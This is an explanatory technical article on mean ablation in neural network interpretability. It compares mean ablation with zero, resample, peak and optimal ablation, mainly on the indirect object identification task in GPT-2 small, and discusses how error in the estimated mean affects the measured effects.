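# Mean ablation of neural network activations and the effect of error in the estimated mean

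## What mean ablation is and how it is computed

Mean ablation is an experiment that measures how much one part of a trained neural network contributes to the network's output. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces that part's output with its average over many inputs, computes the rest of the network as usual, and compares the result with that of the unmodified network. The size of the change suggests how much the network relied on the part's specific response to this input, as opposed to its average response.

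Mean ablation is a method in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used it early on for image classifiers. They wanted to divide the credit for a classifier's accuracy among its filters (units that each scan the image for one pattern), which required switching filters off in many combinations. To switch a filter off, they held its output at its mean over a set of validation images. This stops information from flowing through the filter but leaves the average signal to the next layer unchanged. Switching off the 10 highest-scoring of 17,216 filters reduced the accuracy of the Inception-v3 network from 74% to 38%, and switching off the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Switching off 20 random filters did not change the accuracy.

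Two years later Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used the same replacement on a language model. Later work on language models often returns to their set-up, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both take parts of their procedure from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists mean ablation beside zero ablation (replacing the activation with zeros) and interchange ablation (replacing it with the activation from another input) as ways to test whether a component contributes to a behaviour.

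Experimenters estimate the mean activation from a finite sample of inputs, sometimes a surprisingly small one, because they can't average over every possible input. Any error in that estimate carries over into every effect they measure with it.

### Activations and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Between the text and the logits, the model computes intermediate vectors. The activation a(x) is the vector that one component of the network computes on the input x. The experimenter chooses the component, which can be as small as a single neuron or as large as a whole layer.

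In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and each layer then adds to it. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a set of weights over the positions up to and including the current one, then adding a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total.

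An ablation is an intervention on one of these vectors. The notation do(a = v), from causal inference, means that the experimenter sets the activation to v regardless of the input. Earlier computations stay the same, and later ones use the new value. Setting the activation differs from selecting inputs on which a head happens to output v, because those inputs would also differ from the rest in other ways, and one could not tell which difference had changed the output. Let f(x, v) be some measure of the model's output on input x with the activation set to v. For the unmodified model, this measure is f(x, a(x)).

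### The indirect object identification task

Much of what researchers know about mean ablation comes from one small task, which Wang and colleagues called indirect object identification (IOI). In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". To predict it, a model has to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The answer can come first in the opening clause, as in the example above, or second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store".

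GPT-2 small is good at this task. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 prompts, it gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a lower accuracy of roughly 80%. The lower figure may well come from a stricter test, in which the correct name must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the repeated name.

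To compute the averages, Wang and colleagues built a second set of prompts from the same templates, with three unrelated names in the three slots, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts have the same grammar as IOI prompts, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. People call them ABC prompts, after the pattern of names.

### Measuring the change in the output

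The usual metric on this task is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, a logit difference of d means the model gives the correct name eᵈ times the probability of the wrong one. At zero, the two names are equally likely. The average for GPT-2 small is 3.56, and on a prompt with that value the odds are about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

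Logit difference needs a right answer and a chosen wrong one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, needs neither. If p is the intact model's probability distribution over the next token and q is the ablated model's, it equals

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) ),

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they come apart. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, used its average over inputs to measure how much influence a direction in the residual stream has on the output.

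Both metrics work for a single component. For a whole circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task, researchers usually turn the experiment around: they ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is the name for how well it does. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the circuit's output as

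F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside the circuit,

where M is the full model and ã is the replacement value. On IOI, faithfulness is then the percentage of the full model's logit difference that F recovers. The circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads, at particular token positions, which come to 1.1% of all the (head, position) pairs in the model. It recovered 87% of the logit difference, so roughly 3.1 out of 3.56.

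There are two ways to compute this percentage, and they can give different results from the same runs of the same circuit. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. One can instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose two prompts have logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 in the full model and 3.0 and 1.0 in the circuit. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 out of 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages gives the mean of 75% and 200%, or 137.5%.

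*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a completeness score alongside faithfulness. To compute completeness, one ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should then perform no better than if all of the model were ablated. On the paper's scale, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

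### The procedure

The steps for a single component are as follows.

1. Choose a reference distribution, the population of inputs over which the mean is to be taken. For IOI this is the distribution of ABC prompts.
2. Draw a reference sample x₁, …, xₙ from it, run the intact model on each input, and store the component's activation a(xᵢ).
3. Average the stored vectors, coordinate by coordinate: μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ a(xᵢ). This is an estimate of the true mean μ, the expected value of a(x) over the whole reference distribution.
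4. Draw an evaluation sample of m inputs from the task. Run the model on each of them twice, once untouched and once with μ̂ in place of the component's activation, and let every later layer recompute.
5. Average the difference in the metric.

As a formula, the measured ablation effect is

Δ̂ = (1/m) Σⱼ [ f(xⱼ, μ̂) − f(xⱼ, a(xⱼ)) ].

The quantity to be estimated is Δ = G(μ) − E[f(x, a(x))], where G(v) is the average of f(x, v) over inputs. The m evaluation inputs enter the estimate only through the average taken at the end. The n reference inputs enter through μ̂, which is an argument of f and is the same in all m comparisons.

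The sign of the ablation effect depends on the metric f. Ablating an important component makes the model do worse, so the effect is negative if f is the logit difference and positive if f is a loss. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses a loss measured against the intact model's predictions instead of the true labels. If that loss is KL divergence, the second term of the formula is zero, because a distribution has zero divergence from itself, and the ablation effect is the average divergence.

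One run of the model produces the activations of all its components, so n runs are enough to estimate the mean of every head and every MLP layer. The ablations take more compute, because each component needs its own set of m runs. Ablating the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes n runs for the means, m runs of the intact model and 144m runs with a head ablated. To ablate several components together, as in a test of faithfulness, the experimenter computes each component's mean on the intact model and then fixes all the components at their means in the same run.

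Because the later layers recompute after an ablation, the change in output reflects both the loss of the component and any compensation by other components. A component can therefore contribute substantially to the intact model's output even if ablating it has only a small effect. Wang and colleagues found such compensation when they knocked out a group of heads they called "name movers", which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Other heads that had done hardly any of this copying in the intact model took over part of it.

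### What the average removes and what it keeps

Any activation splits into two parts,

a(x) = μ + (a(x) − μ),

where the first part is the same for every input and the second averages to zero over the reference distribution. Mean ablation deletes the second part. That is all it does, and most of the method's properties follow from it.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs a name. Its activation encodes, roughly, that a name comes next and which name it is. The particular name changes from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes that information. Every prompt calls for a name, so the average preserves that part. The ablated model therefore still has the information that the next word should be a name, but this head no longer helps determine which one.

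Whether information counts as constant depends on the reference distribution. In every IOI prompt some name occurs twice, so a mean over IOI prompts would keep the signal that a name is repeated, which is half of the solution to the task. Wang and colleagues tested the model on IOI prompts but averaged over ABC prompts, in which no name repeats, so that the mean would lack this signal.

People who look for circuits like mean ablation for the same reason. If a task consists entirely of Python code, some component of the model presumably detects that the text is Python, and does so equally on every prompt. Mean ablation preserves that component's output even when the component is outside the circuit. With zero ablation, the researcher would have to include it in the circuit, along with everything else the model needs to handle code. Whether the smaller circuit is the better explanation depends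 on what the researcher wants to explain. For IOI, Miller and colleagues say that zero ablation tests for the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while mean ablation takes it as given that the model will output one.

### One mean or many

So far μ̂ has been a single vector. In a language model, the component has an activation at every token position, and these activations can be averaged in several ways.

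The simplest method averages a component's activations over all positions of all reference inputs and uses that mean at every position, so the replacement carries no information about position. A finer version takes a separate mean for each position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* replaces the activation of component c at position i with the mean activation of c at that position over all reference inputs that are at least i tokens long. If an evaluation prompt is longer than the longest reference input, the extra positions receive the mean over all positions.

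Wang and colleagues also computed a separate mean for each sentence template. The fifth token may be a noun in one template and a verb in another, so a mean across templates would mix the two and represent neither. Within one template, each position has a fixed grammatical role, so the mean keeps that role and loses only the specific names, places and objects.

Li and Janson call an ablation "total" if the replacement value is independent of the input. Replacing activations with a single mean over all inputs is total, but using a separate mean for each template is not, strictly speaking, because the replacement still gives later layers information about which template the input came from. This information is kept deliberately. Finer groupings preserve more of the information in the activation, so the ablation measures the effect of removing a narrower part of it.

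The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. Li and Janson distinguish the plain mean, E[a(X)] over inputs X from the task itself, from the counterfactual mean, E[a(π(X))]. The rule π changes each task input to remove the information that matters for the task while keeping most of the text. The ABC prompts are IOI prompts altered in this way, so the original IOI study used a counterfactual mean. Researchers have to design π for each new task, and many tasks have no natural π.

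### Ablating a direction, a feature or a connection

An experimenter may want to remove less than a component's whole output. If a piece of information lies along one direction u in the residual stream, it is enough to replace the activation along u and leave the rest alone. Belrose and colleagues do this with the formula

x′ = x + P(x̄ − x),

in which x is the hidden state (here a vector inside the model, so a(x) in the notation above), x̄ is its mean, and P is the projection onto u. If u has length 1, then P = uuᵀ. Taking the inner product of both sides with u gives ⟨x′, u⟩ = ⟨x̄, u⟩, so the state now has the average value along u. For any direction w at right angles to u the correction drops out, and ⟨x′, w⟩ = ⟨x, w⟩. In two dimensions, with x = (3, 1), x̄ = (5, 4) and u along the first axis, the result is (5, 1).

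Belrose and colleagues used mean ablation to check their "tuned lens", a trained map that turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. They searched for the directions whose mean ablation changed the lens's prediction the most, then ablated the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of the language model Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and on the model was 0.89.

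Sparse autoencoders give another set of targets. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with most of the weights at zero on any one input:

a(x) ≈ b + Σₖ zₖ(x) dₖ.

The weights zₖ are called latents, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise. Mean-ablating latent k replaces zₖ(x) with its average z̄ₖ, which shifts the activation by (z̄ₖ − zₖ(x)) dₖ and changes nothing else. However, the average can be a value that the latent almost never takes on real inputs. For example, a latent that is zero on 99% of inputs and around 10 on the rest has a mean of about 0.1.

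Finally, Miller and colleagues distinguish node ablation, which changes a component's output for every later component, from edge ablation, which changes it for only one chosen receiver. Edge ablation is possible because the input to any component is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. To ablate the edge from a head A to a later head B, one subtracts A's activation from B's input and adds A's mean, while the other components still receive A's real output. Edge ablation is more precise but takes more work. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested its faithfulness by ablating nodes. An even finer method treats every path from input to output separately, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this impractical.

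### A case with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell whether the result of ablating a component is correct. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the experimenter can read the program that the model runs. Miller and colleagues studied the Tracr model X-Proportion, which outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are the letter x. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and it does not use the first attention layer or the second MLP layer.

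The head in the second layer uses its direct connection from the input embedding only for the position of each token. Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method. Under zero ablation it does, because zeros erase the positional information and the model fails. Under resample ablation, which substitutes the activation from another randomly drawn input, it does not. The positions are the same in every input, so the replacement carries the same positional information and the output does not change.

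Mean ablation can go either way, and a line of algebra shows why. Write the activation on this edge at position i as

eᵢ(x) = pᵢ + tᵢ(x),

where pᵢ encodes the position and tᵢ(x) depends on which character stands there. The mean per position, over n reference inputs, is

μ̂ᵢ = pᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ tᵢ(xⱼ).

Averaging leaves the positional code pᵢ unchanged. The head uses nothing else from this edge, so its behaviour does not change, and the edge is left out of the circuit, as it is with resampling. This holds for any sample size, even n = 1, because pᵢ never varies and so has no estimation error. All the error is in the character term, which the head ignores.

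If all positions are pooled into one mean, the first term becomes the average of the pᵢ. Three positions with the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would each receive (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the head could no longer distinguish them. The pooled mean destroys the positional information that the edge carries, much as zeros would. Two researchers could therefore both report "mean ablation" of this edge and disagree about whether it matters, because one used a separate mean for each position and the other used a pooled mean.

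The choice of replacement has already made methods for finding circuits in this model look less accurate than they were. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic methods that used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but scored them against the edges that zero ablation requires. None got a perfect score. Miller and colleagues later scored the methods against the edges that resample ablation requires, and changed two of them to work on edges, as the third already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

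### How many inputs go into the mean

Published studies estimate means from samples of very different sizes. According to Miller and colleagues, the original IOI study used around seven examples per template. With 15 templates, that is about a hundred prompts in total, but each template has its own mean, so each mean averages only about seven vectors. Averaging so few vectors does not fully remove information about the names, so μ̂ still partly reflects the particular names sampled. Ablation then inserts that information into every evaluation prompt that uses the template.

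Other studies commonly average over on the order of a hundred inputs. Miller and colleagues used 100 ABC prompts in their own comparison of ablation methods on IOI. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in small image networks and estimated the means from 100 randomly selected training samples. They were mainly interested in circuits that provably hold up over a continuous range of replacement values, and used mean ablation as one of the baselines.

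Larger samples are easy to get with image data. Ghorbani and Zou set aside 25,000 ImageNet pictures for validation, which gave them far more inputs to average over than an IOI study with a few dozen or a few hundred prompts. In language tasks, the number of inputs behind each mean also depends on how the activations are grouped. A mean per position uses only the reference inputs long enough to reach that position, so near the end of the longest prompts it may come from one or two sentences, even when the whole reference sample is large.

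## Why the mean is used, and how it compares with other baseline values

Mean ablation requires averaging a component's activation over a reference sample, such as a hundred prompts or thousands of images. This adds work and a new source of error, both of which zero ablation avoids. The usual justification is that zero is an arbitrary value for most components, while later layers can handle the mean. That is roughly right for many components but badly wrong for some, so there are several alternatives to the mean.

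| Ablation | Value put in place of a(x) | Does it depend on x? | Is it random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No | No |
| Mean | μ | No | No |
| Resample | a(X′) for a randomly drawn input X′ | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π alters x to remove the task information | Yes | Often |
| Peak | The most common value of each coordinate | No | No |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that gives the lowest expected loss | No | No |

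### What is wrong with zero

If a head's mean output μ is far from zero, μ is present in the residual stream on every input, and later layers adjust to it during training as they would to a bias (a constant that a layer adds whatever the input). Zero ablation removes both μ and the head's response to the particular input, so a large effect could come entirely from removing μ.

The average squared distance between the real activation and a fixed replacement v shows how much this can matter:

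E‖a(x) − v‖² = tr Σ + ‖μ − v‖²,

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. The mean makes the second term vanish, so no other constant is closer to the real activations on average. Zero adds ‖μ‖². Resampling gives 2 tr Σ, because the replacement varies as much as the activation does. For a head whose mean has length 10 and whose total variance is 1, the three distances are 1 for the mean, 2 for resampling and 101 for zero.

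*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses the difference between zero and mean ablation to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for one task. The method works from the last layer to the first, ablating each component and permanently deleting it if the KL divergence from the intact model rises by less than a threshold. Zero ablation removes a deleted component entirely, while mean ablation replaces it with its mean, a single bias vector that takes almost no memory to store or compute to add.

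One of their tasks was to predict the last letter of an acronym, such as the O in CEO. With zero ablation, they could remove about 20% of the parameters, excluding the embedding matrices, before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving all the MLP layers but only 2 of the 144 attention heads. On IOI, once they allowed the procedure to delete MLP layers too, they removed 72% of the parameters and the model still got 96.5% of prompts right. Zero ablation was also less consistent, as repeated runs with the same threshold gave models of different sizes and accuracies.

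García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that zeros push later components "off-distribution", giving them inputs outside the range they received in training. They did not test this separately from the simpler possibility that the model needs the constant. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because a missing constant would also put later layers in an unfamiliar state.

Zero is sometimes a good baseline. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama plotted the activations of individual neurons inside attention heads in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) and found that most have a roughly symmetric distribution around zero. The mean of such a neuron is close to zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same.

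Training with dropout can also give zero a meaning, because dropout sets random activations to zero and the network learns to manage without them. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would fairly measure the loss of information in a network trained this way. But they object that dropout encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does. Retraining an existing model with dropout doesn't help either, because it produces a different model.

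### One fixed value

The mean is the same for every evaluation input, so it carries no information about which input the model is processing. The same is true of resampling, which substitutes the activation from an independently drawn input, but the result depends on which input is drawn.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) resampled layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they took replacement activations from 15 other prompts. The ablated layer's own contribution to the most likely next token fell to about zero on average, as it should, but it varied substantially between individual replacements. They concluded that resampling needs a reasonably large sample to limit noise.

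Mean ablation takes one run per prompt, while fifteen replacements take fifteen. Repeating the experiment with the same μ̂ gives the same number.

### When the average is not a typical activation

A component's mean activation can be unlike any activation it actually produces. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer squares it, so the network's output is always 1. The mean activation is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0. The measured effect is −1 on every input, even though the network's output is the same whether the component outputs +1 or −1. Resampling replaces the activation with +1 or −1, so the output stays 1 and the measured effect is correctly zero.

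Mean ablation goes wrong here because it averages the activations first and applies the function afterwards. E[a²] is 1, while (E[a])² is 0. For a square, the discrepancy is exactly the variance of a. For any smooth function h of a single activation it is approximately

E[h(a)] − h(μ) ≈ ½ h″(μ) Var(a),

which is small if h is nearly straight around the mean or if the activation hardly varies. Neither is guaranteed in a network full of nonlinear layers.

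Zero ablation fails in the same way in this example because the mean is zero, but it can do much worse in others. If the component instead outputs 4 or 6, and the next layer subtracts 5 before squaring, the intact output is still 1 and mean ablation still gives 0, but zero ablation gives 25.

Pochinkov and colleagues found a real neuron of this type in the language model RoBERTa. Its activations form two peaks, neither of them at zero. The researchers propose peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value instead of its mean. The experimenter sorts the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. In the squaring example this gives +1 or −1, to within the width of a bin, and so the right output.

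Under this proposal, a neuron has a default activation, which it leaves when it detects something relevant. Replacing its activation with a constant always loses what the neuron detected, and also adds noise that grows with the constant's distance from the default. Pochinkov and colleagues tested this on three language models and an image classifier by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10%. The table gives the percentage of correct top predictions with half of the neurons ablated. For resampling, it shows the best result among the versions they tried.

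| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the language models, but it beat the mean by only a percentage point or two, with three random seeds per condition. At 90% ablation the order in RoBERTa reversed, with 11.2% correct for zero, 10.5% for the mean and 6.4% for the peak. The poor result for resampling is somewhat suspect because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, whereas most interpretability work resamples from other prompts of the same task. The experiment also doesn't address the possibility that peak ablation,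 which picks each neuron's most common value separately, may produce a combination just as unusual for the network as the mean.

### Whether any replacement is realistic

The concern about unrealistic values is older than mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who measure the importance of input features by deleting pixels or words have long known that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the measurement reflects the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs. One remedy is to replace each deleted pixel with a value sampled from its distribution given the surrounding pixels.

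Li and Janson argue that this remedy has no useful counterpart inside a network. The activations of different components are nearly deterministic functions of one another, and one can usually work out a neuron's value from the other neurons in its layer. Changing one activation and leaving the rest alone therefore almost always gives a combination that the network could not have produced. This applies to a resampled activation as much as to the mean, even though the resampled vector is ordinary by itself.

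A replacement value should therefore be judged by how later layers respond to it, not by whether it keeps the activations in-distribution. The mean can be more in-distribution than zero only as a matter of degree. An unusual value is harmless if later layers respond to it exactly as they would to the real one, and even a realistic value can do harm by passing them false information.

### Deletion and spoofing

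Li and Janson build their own account on this distinction. They ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They define performance as low loss against the intact model's predictions, and the ablation loss gap as the increase in that loss. They keep everything in the model except the component fixed. The ablation must be total, so the replacement can't depend on the input. Because they ask how well the model *could* have done, they choose the replacement that meets these conditions with the smallest gap.

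Replacing a component's activation can hurt the model in two ways. It can remove information about the input x that later layers would have used, which Li and Janson call deletion. Only this harm reflects what the component contributes. The replacement can also supply false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat x as if it were some other input, or the false information may contradict what the remaining components pass on, which may make later activations incoherent in ways that training did not prepare the model for.

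They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives x the first label with certainty and x′ the second. If the component's information is removed, a sensible model gives each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from the intact prediction is log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the activation for x′ while the model processes x, the model is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

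In the classifier example, the mean is a better baseline than resampling, the reverse of the squaring example. Suppose the component outputs +1 for x and −1 for x′, and a score proportional to this output decides between the labels. Replacing the output with its mean, 0, gives the labels even odds, which is pure deletion. Resampling substitutes the other input's activation half the time, which spoofs the model. The better baseline therefore depends on what the later layers do with the activation.

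### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's way of keeping spoofing to a minimum. Let f(x, v) now be the loss of the ablated model against the intact model's prediction on x, and G(v) its average over inputs, as before. The replacement value is

a* = argmin over v of G(v),

the constant that does the least damage on average. The proof that no total ablation method has a smaller loss gap is short. Take KL divergence as the loss, so that the intact model's own loss is zero. Let V be the replacement value of any total ablation method. It may be a constant, like 0 or μ, or random, like a(X′). The gap is

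Δ = E[f(X, V)] = E[ E[f(X, V) | V] ] = E[G(V)].

The second expression averages over inputs with V fixed, and then over V. Since V is independent of X, fixing V does not change the distribution of X, so the inner average is G(V). Because G(a*) ≤ G(v) for every v, it follows that G(a*) ≤ E[G(V)] = Δ.

This result applies to zero, mean, peak and resample ablation, but not to counterfactual ablation, because a(π(x)) depends on x and may still carry useful information about it.

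Li and Janson conclude from the proof that if another total ablation method has a larger gap, spoofing must account for the whole excess, because the constant a* contains no more information about the input than any other constant. This is consistent with their definition of spoofing. They acknowledge that the optimal gap may not measure deletion alone, because every available value might mislead the model a little. The gap could also understate the effect of deletion. The experimenter fits a* to one task and one loss, and when testing a circuit, fits the constants of all the ablated components together. Constants with that much freedom might make up for some of the missing computation. Scoring the result against the intact model's predictions limits this but probably doesn't rule it out.

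An appendix to the paper connects a* with the mean. If later layers respond linearly, so that the output on input x with activation v is M(x)v + b(x), and if M(X) is independent of the activation, the average squared error is

G(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ Q (v − μ) + tr(QΣ), with Q = E[MᵀM].

The first term is never negative and is zero at v = μ, so the mean is an optimal constant in a linear setting. Mean ablation and optimal ablation then give the same gap, and resampling gives twice that gap, 2 tr(QΣ).

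The independence condition is easy to overlook and probably fails often. For example, a component might output 10 on half of the inputs, where later layers pass this value on to the output, and 0 on the other half, where later layers ignore it. The response is still linear in v on each input. The mean, 5, is off by 5 on every input where the component affects the output, whereas a constant value of 10 would cause no error in the output.

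Li and Janson warn that without linearity, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor estimate. For example, the squaring network's loss under squared error is G(v) = (v² − 1)², which has its minimum of 0 at v = 1 and v = −1 and a local maximum at the mean, v = 0.

There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Optimal ablation therefore needs a small training run for each component, whereas mean ablation only needs an average.

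### How far the baselines disagree on IOI

Li and Janson compared the baselines on the IOI task in GPT-2 small when they published the method in 2024. They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers separately and measured the loss gap as KL divergence. The "counterfactual mean" is the average over altered prompts that the original IOI study used.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
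|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Average gap over all components | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, replacing activations with their mean does about three times as much damage as replacing them with the best constant. Resampling does five to six times as much, and setting them to zero does nine times as much. In the linear case, the mean and the best constant would do equal damage, so GPT-2 small is evidently far from that case on this task. Error in the estimated mean can explain little of the difference, because Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts.

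The methods differ more in their average gaps than in their median gaps. Mean ablation's average gap is nearly twelve times that of optimal ablation, which suggests that a minority of components with very large gaps dominates the average. The same goes for counterfactual ablation, whose median gap nearly matches the optimal one but whose average gap is more than eight times the optimal one.

The correlations measure how similarly two methods rank the components, not how closely they agree on the size of each effect. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier measures, because a prompt and its altered version share most of their words and the replacement seldom conflicts with the rest of the network. Compared with counterfactual ablation, the mean and resampling rank the components equally well, and zero is clearly worse. Someone who only wants to know which heads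 matter most would therefore lose little by choosing the mean over resampling, but each column gives a different answer for how much a head matters. Counterfactual ablation is also not a ground truth, so optimal ablation's correlation of 0.907 shows only that it agrees with a respected method.

The baseline affects how well a whole circuit appears to explain a model's behavior. Li and Janson searched for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. When they replaced the values on all other connections with optimal constants, the circuits they found had a loss 32% lower than those found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

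Li and Janson also checked a circuit that human researchers had worked out by hand. Under the older baselines, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss, which would suggest that the hand-made circuit was poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since the people who built the circuit understood the mechanism in detail. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the hand-made circuit is close to correct, which a faithfulness test should itself establish. Miller and colleagues found that such tests are also sensitive to several choices other than the baseline.

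The choice of baseline also affects where a fact seems to be stored in a network. Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores one part of the network at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability comes back. In GPT-2 XL, after corruption with random noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token brought back at most 20.2%. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead, and this gave a much sharper picture of which layers matter. Restoring layers 30 to 34 then brought back 42.6%, while the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 brought back only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

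### Comparisons from 2026

Li and Janson's single-component results come from one small model and one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives a newer comparison on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Its main experiments use zero ablation, although it describes zero as an arbitrary value. An appendix repeats them using the mean over altered versions of the target task's prompts.

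Each experiment ablates the circuit for one task and measures how far accuracy falls on the same task or another. Six tasks and five models give 180 accuracy drops for each condition. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the correlation between accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation was 0.97 for both of the gradient-based methods used to pick the circuits. In stricter versions of the circuits, which keep only the components that recur across more of the prompts, it was between 0.90 and 0.97. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one method and 0.80 with the other, and it rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 in the stricter versions.

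The paper's conclusions held when mean ablation replaced zero ablation, but some of the measurements changed. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. For neuron circuits, it rose from 29.4 points under zero ablation to 36.1 under mean ablation with the first method, and from 26.8 to 30.7 with the second. In the two Llama models, some neuron circuits looked less important under mean ablation. Their necessity (the accuracy lost beyond that from ablating a random set of the same size, as a share of normal accuracy) fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.39 and 0.36.

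These high correlations are compatible with the earlier disagreement. Li and Janson ablated one component at a time and measured a change in probabilities, whereas here the experimenters removed whole circuits at once and counted wrong answers. If a model loses much of its MLP layers, it will fail under either baseline. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would be 1 even if one method always gave exactly twice the drop of the other.

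In 2026, an independent researcher found a much sharper disagreement between zero and mean ablation in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and found a latent that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, then looked for the attention head behind it using 2,000 sequences in which a token appears twice. Zero-ablating head 3 cut the latent's activation by 57%, while the other heads had much smaller effects, so a single head seemed to drive the latent. This apparent circuit disappeared under mean ablation. Mean-ablating head 3 raised the latent's activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%.

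Replacing head 3's output with its mean leaves the latent at 107% of its normal activation, while replacing it with zero leaves the latent at 43%. The researcher attributed the drop to the zeros, which never occur as a head output in training. More specifically, the difference between the two results is the effect of the mean, because zero ablation removes both the mean and the variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Head 3 apparently supports the latent through a constant output, and its response to the particular sequence adds little.

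Even that may give mean ablation too much credit. The mean was taken over the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition, so it may well have kept some of the repetition signal. The ABC prompts in the IOI study remove that signal. The experiment also covers only one layer and includes no resampling result that could settle the question. But when head 6 was the target, another latent in the same autoencoder fell by about 30% under both methods, so the two don't always disagree.

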